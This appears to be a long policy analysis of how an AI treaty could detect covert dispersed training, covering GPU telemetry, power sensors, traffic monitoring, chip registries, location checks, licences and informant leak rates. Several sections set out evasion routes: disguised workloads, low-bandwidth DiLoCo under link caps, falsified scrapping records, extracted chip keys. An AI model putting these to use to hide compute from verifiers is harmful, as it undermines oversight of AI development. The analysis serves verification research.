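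In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used once-a-second readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They ran 1,404 jobs, including training, chatbots, scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining, on nine types of chip. Their classifier identified 98.9% of the training and mistook 3.1% of the other work for training.

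Over five rounds, they then invented disguises and retrained the classifier to recognise them. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings and at first escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After retraining on similar tricks, the classifier caught 43 to 87% of attempts of a kind it hadn't seen. It did much better when training used several chips, detecting at least 99.6% of disguised jobs, because the exchanges between chips are hard to conceal. This is encouraging for a verifier, because even a small site in a dispersed run would normally have several chips that exchange data at every step.

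Rahman and Tajdari point out that the approach of Seferis and Fist fails if customers can disguise training from the cloud company. Their results suggest that customers usually can't, at least if the company keeps updating its classifier. Cloud companies can trust the readings from their machines because they control them. An owner that trains on its own chips could forge the readings, so inspectors would need tamper-resistant hardware, which doesn't yet exist in a suitable form.

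Outside sensors avoid this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 chip and recorded five seconds at a time. Their classifier distinguished training, ordinary use of a model, and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They tried disguising training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69%. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, although it had not been trained on them. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88% of the time until they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the chip updates the model.

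Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a single power meter for a whole facility would be enough to detect training. In ordinary training, all the chips compute together and then pause to exchange gradients, about once a second, so the power draw has a regular rhythm. Their detector follows this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down, and needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the detector still caught 87% of these runs within a day. In a small training test, the same disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to reach a given loss.

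| Study | Sensor | Main result | Hardest disguise | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | the chip's own readings | 98.9% of training detected, 3.1% false alarms | 43–87% detected | 1,404 jobs on nine types of chip |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | probe on one chip's power cable | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with the extra rule | 1,610 recordings from one chip |
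| Kimpson and colleagues | power meter for a whole facility | at least 96% detected, 1% false alarms | 87% detected within a day, 0.1% false alarms | simulated power readings |

The power meter would probably be less effective at the small sites in a dispersed run. The rhythm is strong when many chips pause together, but Kimpson and colleagues found that it changed the power draw of a single A100 by only about 0.4%. Nobody seems to have measured a site with sixteen chips. A site in an office building would also share its electricity supply with lifts, lights and air conditioning.

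A positive result also proves less at a small site than at a large one, because the law would allow small training runs. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that where some training is permitted, their detector can't establish how large a run is. Training at a small site would be suspicious if the site also exchanged data steadily with other sites. A cloud company could see both, but outside the cloud a verifier would have to find the site before attaching a sensor to it.

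### Traffic from privately owned sites

If the cheater owns the chips, internet providers would hold the main record of joint training. Rahman rates the effectiveness of monitoring by these providers as "very low" against both companies and states. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a provider can see how much data a customer sends and where it goes, but not what it contains. In Rahman's simulations, a network of small sites can exceed 10²⁵ FLOP with less than 40 megabits a second of traffic per site. The average American connection can download 310 megabits a second and upload 57.

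This comparison makes the traffic look more ordinary than it is, since few households use their full connection day and night. A site that sent 40 megabits a second continuously would use 70% of the average American upload capacity and send about 13 terabytes a month. It would stand out on a residential street, but probably not among businesses, many of which send backups or security video around the clock over much faster lines.

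Even when traffic is encrypted, the size and timing of its packets reveal information. *FLARE* (2025) describes earlier research in which observers used these patterns to work out which websites people were visiting, even through Tor, a network designed to prevent this. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) applied the idea to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send their updates to a central server, much as replicas do in DiLoCo. It tested whether classifiers could tell from the traffic which of two kinds of neural network the devices were training. The best classifier was right every time, and two others were right 95.7% of the time.

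These percentages come from only 23 recordings, so 95.7% means one mistake. All the devices were simulated on one computer with a gaming graphics card, and the neural networks were small models for images and time series. More importantly, the classifiers only had to distinguish between two kinds of training, while a verifier would have the far harder task of picking out training from all other internet traffic.

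In a country with 100 million internet connections, even a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag a million innocent customers in the search for a network of 34 sites. A cheater can also make encrypted traffic hard to recognise, and according to Rahman this needn't slow the training. Rahman wants more research before ruling the approach out, but thinks the problem favours the evader.

Traffic records may be more useful after inspectors have found one site by other means. Inspectors could then check which addresses that site regularly exchanged data with, and when, instead of searching a whole country. Rahman expects a cheater to be able to obscure these links too, so the records might not reveal the other sites. The records would also be of little help against a state, which can tell its own internet providers what to keep and what to hand over. If all the sites are in one country, their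 traffic may never cross a border where a foreign intelligence service could observe it.

Verifiers have better prospects at declared data centres, where they can install their own equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record a time-stamped fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The owner would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes devices that log random samples of the traffic between machines, although encryption could make the samples unreadable. Such equipment could stop a declared data centre from secretly joining a dispersed run, and the cheater would then have to rely entirely on undeclared chips. It wouldn't find those chips at a hidden site.

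### Slower connections for everyone

A government could limit connection speeds to make joint training too slow, rather than look for the traffic it produces. In Rahman's simulations, a large company could still afford a 10²⁵ FLOP run with links of 30 megabits a second, but the run cost about 24 times as much at 10 megabits a second. An effective cap would therefore have to be well below 30 megabits a second, less than a tenth of the average American download speed.

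A cap that low would disrupt video calls, remote work and medical imaging to stop a few networks that may not exist. If the government exempted businesses that needed faster connections, a cheater could pose as one. Rahman calls the burden "extreme" and advises against general caps. He rates them as highly effective against companies, presumably if a government could enforce them, but doubts that it could, because there are too many internet customers to check. He rates their effectiveness against a state as low. A cheating government could give its own sites faster lines.

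Limits on declared AI facilities would affect far fewer people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes dividing chips into groups called pods, with fast links inside each pod and slow links between them. The slow links are meant to make large training runs about 100 times slower while still letting the chips serve models to users. This is possible because training with data parallelism sends a number for every parameter at each step, while someone using a chatbot exchanges only a few words at a time.

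Low-communication training removes much of this difference. Suppose the links between pods are limited to one gigabyte a second and the model has 100 billion parameters. A gradient at 16 bits per parameter is 200 gigabytes, so sending one and receiving the average takes 400 seconds. If a training step takes four seconds, data parallelism runs about 100 times slower, as intended. With DiLoCo and 100 inner steps, the pods exchange data only once per 400 seconds of training. If they also round the numbers to 4 bits, the exchange takes 100 seconds and can happen while the chips keep working, so the limit causes hardly any delay.

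### Limits built into chips

Chip makers could build such limits into the hardware so that they also apply at undeclared sites. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a version called Fixed Set, in which chips could communicate quickly with an approved set of other chips but only slowly with any others. Rahman writes that this would directly block the communication DiLoCo depends on.

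That depends on how slow the outside links are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a related proposal, from a US government request for comments, to limit communication outside the approved group to less than one gigabyte (8,000 megabits) a second. This is 200 times the traffic of Rahman's sites, so a limit at that level wouldn't affect DiLoCo over ordinary internet connections.

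The limit would have to be 800 times stricter to raise costs as much as in the 10-megabit simulation. Chatbots could probably still work, because text uses little data. But copying a 600-gigabyte model onto the chips would take more than five days, and work with video or large scientific datasets would be impractical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no quantitative analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training but allow legitimate high-performance computing.

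The limit would also have to cover more than chip-to-chip links. DiLoCo doesn't need direct links between chips at different sites, because the ordinary computer that houses the chips can send an update over the internet like any other file. Restricting everything that leaves the chip would cover that route, but it would also slow down the owner's legitimate work.

Fixed Set could still be useful against a cheater who ignored the registration threshold and put 100 undeclared chips in one building. If the approved sets had at most 16 chips, the cheater would have to train as though the chips were spread across seven separate sites.

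Networking limits inside chips would take many years to matter, though. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as speculative, its lowest category of readiness. Rahman notes that current chips lack such mechanisms and that manufacturers can't add them later unless the chips already have suitable firmware. A cheater could therefore keep using older chips without the limits for as long as those chips remained useful.

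## Counting chips across a whole country

Monitoring a site's traffic or power use helps only if the verifier already knows about the site. A verifier who counts chips can start from the number a country should have and look for any that are missing.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart prefer counting chips to searching for secret data centres, for four reasons. Advances in distributed training will let many data centres act as one, so finding the large ones is no longer enough. Covert data centres may be hard to detect anyway. Chips are more closely tied than buildings to AI activity, which is what a treaty regulates. And only a few companies make AI chips, so a verifier can monitor the supply chain. Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centres but expect the chip count to be more reliable. They also warn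 that verifiers may need to monitor fairly small data centres, since sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run.

The supply-chain argument is strongest for countries that import their chips. If a country makes its own chips, its government also controls the factory records, so other countries have to inspect the factories.

### A balance sheet for chips

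A chip registry records who holds each chip and where. According to Rahman, Fist and Grunewald proposed one in 2023 to enforce export controls, with owners obliged to report possession, transfers and scrapping, and the MIRI draft takes up the idea. But a registry contains only what owners report. To find out what they left out, a verifier has to compare it with an independent figure for how many chips should be in the country:

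U = (M + I) − (E + S) − V

M is the number of chips made in the country, I the number imported, E the number exported and S the number scrapped. V is the number inspectors have verified at declared sites, and U is the unexplained remainder. Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation for uranium and plutonium and call the result "material unaccounted for".

Suppose a country has made 100,000 chips, imported 1,150,000, exported 150,000 and scrapped 100,000. It should have a million. If inspectors verify 970,000, then 30,000 are unaccounted for. Some may be in a secret training network, but others may be broken chips in a storeroom or chips that a bankrupt company sold without paperwork. The gap is a reason for inspectors to keep looking, but it doesn't prove that anyone has cheated.

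The MIRI draft lets owners keep up to 16 H100-equivalents unregistered, so those chips also end up in the remainder. If 2,000 labs and companies each own one eight-chip server, the remainder includes 16,000 legally held chips. This is another reason to have small owners file a short declaration.

### How large a gap a secret network leaves

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The 544 chips in Rahman's 34-site network for 10²⁵ FLOP are 0.003% of that, and the 75,296 chips in the 4,706-site network for 10²⁶ FLOP are about 0.5%. Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, gave a world total of around 20 million in May 2026, which lowers the second share to just under 0.4%.

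Whether a count can reveal such a network depends on the count's error. Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents, and the mistakes in its records are random, with a standard error of 1%, or 10,000 chips. The verifier investigates whenever more than 20,000 chips, or two standard errors, are missing. An honest country would trigger an investigation in about 2% of counts. The table shows how often a cheating country would trigger one, for this standard error and two smaller ones.

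| Simulated run | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock, December 2025 | Chance of an alarm, 1% error | 0.1% error | 0.01% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | 0.0002% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 544 | 0.003% | 3% | 7% | over 99% |
| Llama 3.1-405B's compute | 9,850 | 0.06% | 16% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 75,296 | 0.5% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Even a fairly rough count would expose the largest network. To detect the 10²⁵ run, the verifier would have to know the number of chips in the country to within about a hundred. No realistic count could detect the 32 chips needed to break the MIRI draft's limit, because it would raise an alarm almost as often in a country that was complying.

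Even a worldwide registry that contained 99% of all chips in December 2025 would have left out 157,000 chips, enough for two networks of the largest kind or 288 of the kind that reaches 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Where the errors come from

Public estimates are far too imprecise for this. Nvidia reports revenue rather than chip counts, so Epoch AI estimates how each quarter's revenue divides among chip models and converts it into units using estimated prices. Nvidia supplies at least 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. If the price estimates were 10% too low, the world total would be too high by nearly a million H100-equivalents, over twelve times the size of the largest simulated network.

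The estimate also leaves out some chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and goes back only to 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. Leaving out older chips hardly affects the total, because most computing capacity is new. But the missing chips include the earliest A100s, and the A100 is one of the chips used in the cheapest networks in Rahman's simulator.

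The number of chips is growing so fast that a count goes out of date within months. The same summary puts growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. Applying that range to the December 2025 total gives 42 to 64 million H100-equivalents in December 2026. As the total grows, a secret network of fixed size becomes a smaller share of it, and so harder to find.

Inspectors with access to factory records and data centres would count chips far more accurately than outside analysts. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so much of the inspectors' work would be simple. Most errors would come from counting the chips of smaller owners. If ownership in the million-chip country looked similar, those owners would have 290,000 chips, and keeping the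 total error to 0.1% would require counting them to within about 0.3%.

Scrapping is another weak point. Epoch AI assumes that an Nvidia chip lasts three to six years, so a country with a stable stock of a million chips would retire between 170,000 and 330,000 a year. If 1% of the scrapping certificates were false, at least 1,700 working chips would disappear from the records each year, three times as many as the 10²⁵ network needs. This is a good reason for the draft's rule that a broken chip counts as working until the international body has certified its destruction.

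Smuggling also distorts the count. Smuggled chips don't appear in the import records of the country that receives them, so they aren't included in its remainder of unaccounted-for chips. They are missing instead from the country that officially bought them. A verifier has to compare accounts across countries to notice this, and a country outside the agreement may not share its records.

The amounts smuggled are large compared with a dispersed network. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that, according to US Senator Mike Rounds's office, reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each. At Rahman's price of $25,000 per H100, $100 million could buy up to 4,000 chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026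 with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars. Each billion could buy up to 40,000 H100s.

The errors in all these examples are accidental. A government that wanted to cheat could choose where to make them, for instance by overstating its exports or scrapping by exactly the number of chips it had hidden. The table's percentages therefore apply best to a private cheater in a country with honest records. If the state itself is cheating, a count is only as reliable as the records the state can't alter, such as those of foreign suppliers.

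### Dispersal leaves more chips to explain

Rahman considers a registry especially effective against dispersed training, because a dispersed run needs more hardware than a central one. The simulated 10²⁶ run is the extreme case, needing 38 times as many chips as the roughly 2,000 in a single cluster. In the example with a 1% error, a count would almost always catch the dispersed network, but would catch a hidden cluster of 2,000 chips only about 4% of the time. Splitting up a very large run to escape inspectors who look for buildings therefore makes it much easier to detect by counting chips.

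The effect is weaker for smaller runs. Dispersal raises the requirement for 10²⁵ FLOP from about 200 chips to 544, and a national count would probably miss either number. A cheater in a hurry would be easier to detect, because finishing the 10²⁵ FLOP run in six months instead of two years would require a network of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which a count with a 0.1% error would almost certainly reveal.

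A verifier shouldn't rely on the overhead staying high. With better compression, the 10²⁶ run might need only several hundred sites. If 10,000 chips were missing, the chance of an alarm at a 1% error would fall from near certainty to about one in six. A cheater who only wants to cross the legal limit, without matching a central run's quality, needs just 2,000 chips anyway.

### Chips that are already in use

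When any agreement began, companies would already own millions of chips bought before there was a registry. Under the MIRI draft, governments would find these chips in a first round and move them into fewer, monitored buildings, while tracking new chips from the factory. Scher and colleagues would combine mandatory reporting and supply-chain records with intelligence work, public information, power monitoring, inspections and tips from insiders. Scher and Thiergart describe the same two steps, in which inspectors establish where the chips are at one point in time, and cameras or devices in the chips then ensure that they stay there.

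Moving chips into large centres makes later counts easier and small sites more conspicuous. If most legitimate users rented their computing from large centres, a shipment of servers to an ordinary office would be unusual. The exemption for 16 H100-equivalents limits this benefit, since some offices could still have servers legally.

The first count is the most vulnerable part of the system. Later counts can detect a chip that has left a declared site, but not one that its owner never declared. Only past sales and production records can reveal an undeclared chip, though for most of the stock these records are recent. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was less than a year old.

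A registry of only new chips would miss the existing ones, and in December 2025 there were enough of those for about 200 networks like the one in the 10²⁶ simulation. If the total stock kept tripling every year, the registry would cover two-thirds of it after one year and eight-ninths after two, but the older chips would lose their usefulness to a cheater only as they wore out.

Old chips also lack the technical checks that researchers have proposed for new ones. A chip that proves its location or stops working unless authorized needs a secret key that its owner can't extract and built-in software that its owner can't replace. Manufacturers can't add these features, or built-in networking limits, to many of the chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a second, tamper-resistant processor next to an old chip, which requires finding the chip first.

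### Chips that prove where they are

In 2024, Brass and Aarne proposed a way to locate a chip from the time its signals take to travel. It works as follows:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long this took. Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip can't be farther away than d = c × t / 2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time for the round trip.
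4. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere within all of their circles.

A reply after 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, or about 400 if the signal went through optical fibre, where light is a third slower. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer. The random number prevents the owner from preparing an answer in advance. Scher and Thiergart point out that the main weakness is the secret key. Anyone who extracted it could put it in another machine near the landmark and move the real chip elsewhere.

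In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared signal timing with alternatives such as video inspections, inspections by mail and inventory software. It judged signal timing to be the most robust and practical option if physical inspectors follow up suspicious results, but warned that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It also recommended making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales.

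Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius covers twice the area of Greater London. This accuracy can show that a chip has left the country, which is enough for export controls, but it can't show whether sixteen chips are in their declared office or across town, or whether 500 chips are in one building or thirty.

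Rahman writes that location verification would rule out distributed training if enough chips had it, because either the chips would report where they were or a large number would stop responding, which would alert the authorities. This seems too optimistic, since a chip's location doesn't show whether it is training a model together with chips elsewhere. Thirty-four small sites could all report their true locations and look like 34 ordinary owners. The method would mainly stop a cheater from using chips that don't appear in any records.

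When only a few chips stop responding, the reason is also ambiguous. If 544 chips out of a million stopped, that would be 0.05%, and repairs or network failures might take more than that offline on any given day.

### Licences that expire

Kulp and colleagues, who proposed the Fixed Set limit on networking, also proposed a stronger measure called offline licensing. A chip works only while it has a valid licence, which its owner must periodically renew with a governing authority. The authority could refuse to renew the licence of a chip that isn't at its declared site. A verifier can use location checks to find out that a chip is missing, but an expired licence also makes the chip useless to whoever has it.

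The length of the licence limits how much training a hidden network can do after its last renewal:

C = n × r × u × L

Here n is the number of chips, r the rated speed of each, u the share of that speed they achieve and L the time left on the licence. At 40% of their 8-bit speed, 544 H100s with 30-day licences could perform 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations before they stopped, slightly more than the MIRI draft allows for a whole training run. With 7-day licences they could perform only 2.6 × 10²³. A network of two sites with 32 chips in total could perform at most 7 × 10²², even with 30-day licences. Licences would therefore limit the small networks that a chip count can't detect.

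With short licences, a mistake by the authority or a server failure would stop an honest owner's chips, such as a hospital's, within days. In a treaty between rivals, it also matters who issues the licences. A government that issued its own could renew them for its secret sites, but few governments would let a foreign rival switch off their chips. Requiring approval from both governments would reduce the risk of renewals for secret sites, but each could block the other's renewals.

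### What tracking exists in December 2026

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software collects data from the servers and, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), also uses communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect.

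Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips. If each were equivalent to two H100s, they would make up about 1% of the world's capacity in May 2026. The requirement also doesn't apply to universities, government agencies or companies that own chips for their own use, and these are the most likely owners of a small hidden site.

The software is weakest on the chips that matter most for dispersed training. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software supports Nvidia's last three generations, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Rahman's cheapest networks use H100s and GH200s, which are Hopper chips, and A100s, which are older still.

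American law doesn't yet require location checks on chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require them for advanced chips that go abroad. Congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, but that bill had not passed by early December 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

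The Chip Security Act may not lead to signal-based checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which also accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to act, and Eastland reports that the bill has changed little since, so the requirement might not take effect until the end of 2027.

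Even then, the act would cover only exported chips, not those that stay in the United States or those that China makes for itself. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, claims without a source that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. If all of them were Ascend 910Cs, they would equal about 350,000 H100s, more than four times what the 10²⁶ network needs. An agreement between the two countries would need a joint system for the chips that each keeps at home.

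### Accounting among other methods of verification

Counting chips shows how many exist, but not what they are used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a second kind of accounting, in which a data centre records how its chip-hours are used and shows that too few are left over for a forbidden run. The two accounts depend on each other. If 0.1% of the hours of a million declared chips went unexplained over two years, those hours would be as useful to a cheater as 1,000 missing chips.

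Baker and colleagues set out a fuller scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They divide the task into checking what owners declare and checking that nobody has left anything out. The second part includes checking for hidden data centres and "large, decentralized collections of AI chips", which is the purpose of a chip count. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheater who defeats one may still be caught by another. The last two columns of the table are inferences from what each layer requires.

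| Layer | What it uses | Can it reach a hidden small site? | Older or mixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | the chip's own records of its activity | only if the chip has them and they still report | insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | devices that read data passing between chips | no, someone has to install them | can be added to existing chips |
| Analog sensors | measurements such as power use | no, for the same reason | can be added to existing chips |
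| Whistleblower programmes | staff who report violations | yes | makes no difference |
| Interviews | questions to staff | yes | makes no difference |
| National intelligence | spies, hacking and intercepted signals | yes | makes no difference |

A count supports all six. Inspectors can use it to work out how many chips the taps and sensors should cover, and a large number of unaccounted-for chips gives intelligence services a reason to search. Baker and colleagues don't claim to cover every small site, and they limit their analysis to the use of thousands of chips for several months. That includes the simulated network for 10²⁶ FLOP but excludes the 544 chips for 10²⁵ and the 32 for 10²⁴.

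*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the more pessimistic assumption that developers can train large models across many data centres with very little loss of efficiency. It concludes that verification has to include small data centres as well as large ones. The assumption is prudent for planning, but it removes the verifier's advantage from dispersal overhead. A 10²⁶ run would then need only about 2,000 chips, too few to show up in a national count unless its error were very small.

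They think states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme relies on special hardware in each data centre and on a jointly trusted centre that checks the results without exposing secrets. They expect countries acting alone to learn only the broad outlines of a rival's activities, such as its investment in chips and power. A few dozen small sites wouldn't show up at that level of detail.

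Mixed hardware creates a problem for all these schemes. Harack and colleagues concentrate on specialised AI chips because these far outperform other hardware, and Scher and Thiergart would define a list of AI chips and exclude the rest. But such a list might leave out consumer graphics cards like those used to train Pluralis-8B. Rahman adds that a cheater could combine tracked chips with older, unregistered ones to push a run over the limit. If half of the 544 chips in a network were at declared small sites with plausible owners, only 272 would be missing from the count. The number of missing chips is therefore a poor guide to the size of a secret run, which could use about twice as many.

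## Staff, leaks and inspections across many sites

Every site in a dispersed network needs people to buy its chips, find a room with enough power, install the machines and repair them. A national chip count would probably miss a network of a few hundred chips, but one of these people might report it, or inspectors might visit one of the sites.

### How many people a network needs

Rahman argues that a dispersed run takes a much larger team than a central one, which a few people could in principle operate inside a single secure building. But the paper gives no headcount. The estimates in the table rest on these assumptions:

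- Chips fail at the rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3.1-405B, once per 50,000 chip-hours. Each failure takes one visit, and a technician makes one visit per working day.
- Installation takes six person-days at a site with 16 chips and ten at a site with 50. The cheater equips all the sites within six months.
- One person can find and manage premises for 25 sites.
- Buying, finance and central engineering take 10 people for the smallest network, 20 and 50 for the next two, and 100 for the largest. The engineers run the training software, prepare the text and monitor the sites.

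Only the failure rate comes from measurements. The last column shows a cruder alternative, three people per site.

| Sites | Chips | Failures in 740 days | Repair staff | Installers | Premises staff | Central staff | Total | Three per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| 34 | 544 | 193 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 102 |
| 625 | 31,250 | 11,100 | 25 | 60 | 25 | 50 | 160 | 1,875 |
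| 4,706 | 75,296 | 26,700 | 60 | 260 | 190 | 100 | 610 | 14,118 |

According to Rahman, the number of people who could report an operation is proportional to its number of sites. This is roughly true of installers and premises staff, but repairs depend on the number of chips, and a single cluster would need most of the same engineers. Dispersal still adds repairs because it requires more chips. A central run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 200 chips would have about 71 failures in two years, compared with 193 for the 34-site network.

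At Meta's failure rate, a site with 16 chips would have a failure about every 130 days. Even if each failure stopped the whole site for two days, the site would lose just 1.5% of its training time, so the cheater wouldn't need a technician at every site. Old chips in an ordinary office might fail more often than those in Meta's professionally run data centre, but engineers can fix some failures remotely.

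Three full-time employees per site would also be expensive. At $100,000 a year each, they would cost $600,000 per site over two years, compared with about $700,000 for the hardware at each of the 625 sites. The table's lower totals are probably closer to the number of paid staff, while the higher ones might be closer to the number of people who notice something, including landlords, electricians and neighbours.

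### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose each of n insiders has the same small chance p of exposing the operation in any year, independently of the others. Over t years, the expected number of leaks is n × p × t, and the chance of at least one is

L = 1 − e^(−npt)

Let p be the probability that any one insider leaks in a given year. With 1,875 insiders over two years, the chance of a leak is 98% if p is 0.001, but only 1.5% if p is 0.000004. The model is therefore of little use without a good estimate of p.

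The best-known estimates of p come from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which used a similar model to argue that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have come to light long ago. Grimes took three scandals exposed by insiders and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out. This gives a lower bound for p of roughly 0.69 / (n × t).

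| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (PRISM) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

The highest of these values is a quarter of 0.001, and with 1,875 insiders over two years it gives a 60% chance of a leak. The formula Grimes used also caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, however many people know, so a p of 0.001 gives 82% instead of 98%.

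A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) showed in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes had misapplied the formula to conspiracies whose membership changes over time. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction*, and the error doesn't affect conspiracies with constant membership. Martin Robbins's objection in the same discussion is harder to answer. He pointed out that one of the three values is over 50 times larger than the other two, and that three such values can't support a general estimate of p. Richard Tol also thought there were too few observations to support any conclusion.

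Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes's sample may make leaks look more common than they are, because all three cases are conspiracies that failed and nobody knows how many others have stayed secret. Grimes also counted everyone in a large institution instead of only the people who knew, which makes p too low. If only the 28 analysts who did the FBI's hair comparisons had known about the problem, p would be about 0.004, or 17 times higher than the published value.

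Plausible values of p therefore span a factor of a thousand. The table shows what they imply for a run of two years.

| Sites | Insiders | p = 0.000004 | p = 0.000245 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 25 | 0.02% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 34 | 102 | 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 56% |
| 625 | 160 | 0.1% | 8% | 27% | 72% |
| 625 | 1,875 | 1.5% | 60% | 98% | over 99% |
| 4,706 | 610 | 0.5% | 26% | 70% | 99% |
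| 4,706 | 14,118 | 11% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The largest network would probably leak unless p is very low or its staff is small. The 34-site network would probably stay secret under most of these assumptions. A verifier shouldn't count on informants to expose a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and should count on them even less for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on two sites.

### People who don't know what they are part of

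Most workers in a dispersed network wouldn't need to know its purpose. An electrician would see a room that needs more power, and an installer would see two ordinary servers. Hagen quotes the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, who notes that people can take part in a conspiracy without realising it. Grimes agrees that only people with adequate knowledge of the deception should count towards n.

It therefore matters what the law makes reportable. If the only offence is training a forbidden model, perhaps only the central staff could recognise the offence, and 625 sites might need no more of them than one large cluster. With 50 people and a p of 0.001, the chance of a leak in two years is about 10%. If owners must also declare every site they control, a technician who services several undeclared sites has something to report without understanding what the chips compute.

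A small staff also means that each person knows more. The single repair technician in the 34-site estimate would visit all the sites. In the 625-site network, each of the 25 technicians would know roughly 25 addresses. A cheater could employ more people and tell each of them less, but then more people might become suspicious.

Dentith points out that the informants in Grimes's three cases worked for the institutions but hadn't taken part in the wrongdoing. Frederic Whitehurst, for instance, reported fraud by others in his FBI laboratory. A verifier should therefore make it easy for accountants, technicians and suppliers to come forward, as well as AI researchers. MIRI writes that the draft treaty offers incentives and protection to researchers who report secret operations, and the treaty could offer the same to everyone who handles chips.

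Hagen also objects that a leak often changes nothing. In 2006, a technician at the telephone company AT&T alleged that it was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data, and two of the agency's employees also revealed relevant information. The programme was acknowledged only when Edward Snowden produced documents. Similarly, Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded.

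This objection is weaker where inspectors can act on a tip. An informant who gives one correct address doesn't need to prove anything about the whole operation, because inspectors can go there and look for chips. But the tip has to arrive in time. The philosopher David Coady, whom Hagen cites, notes that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. Once a cheater finishes the training run, the model can be copied, and exposure a year later may not undo that.

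### Paying informants

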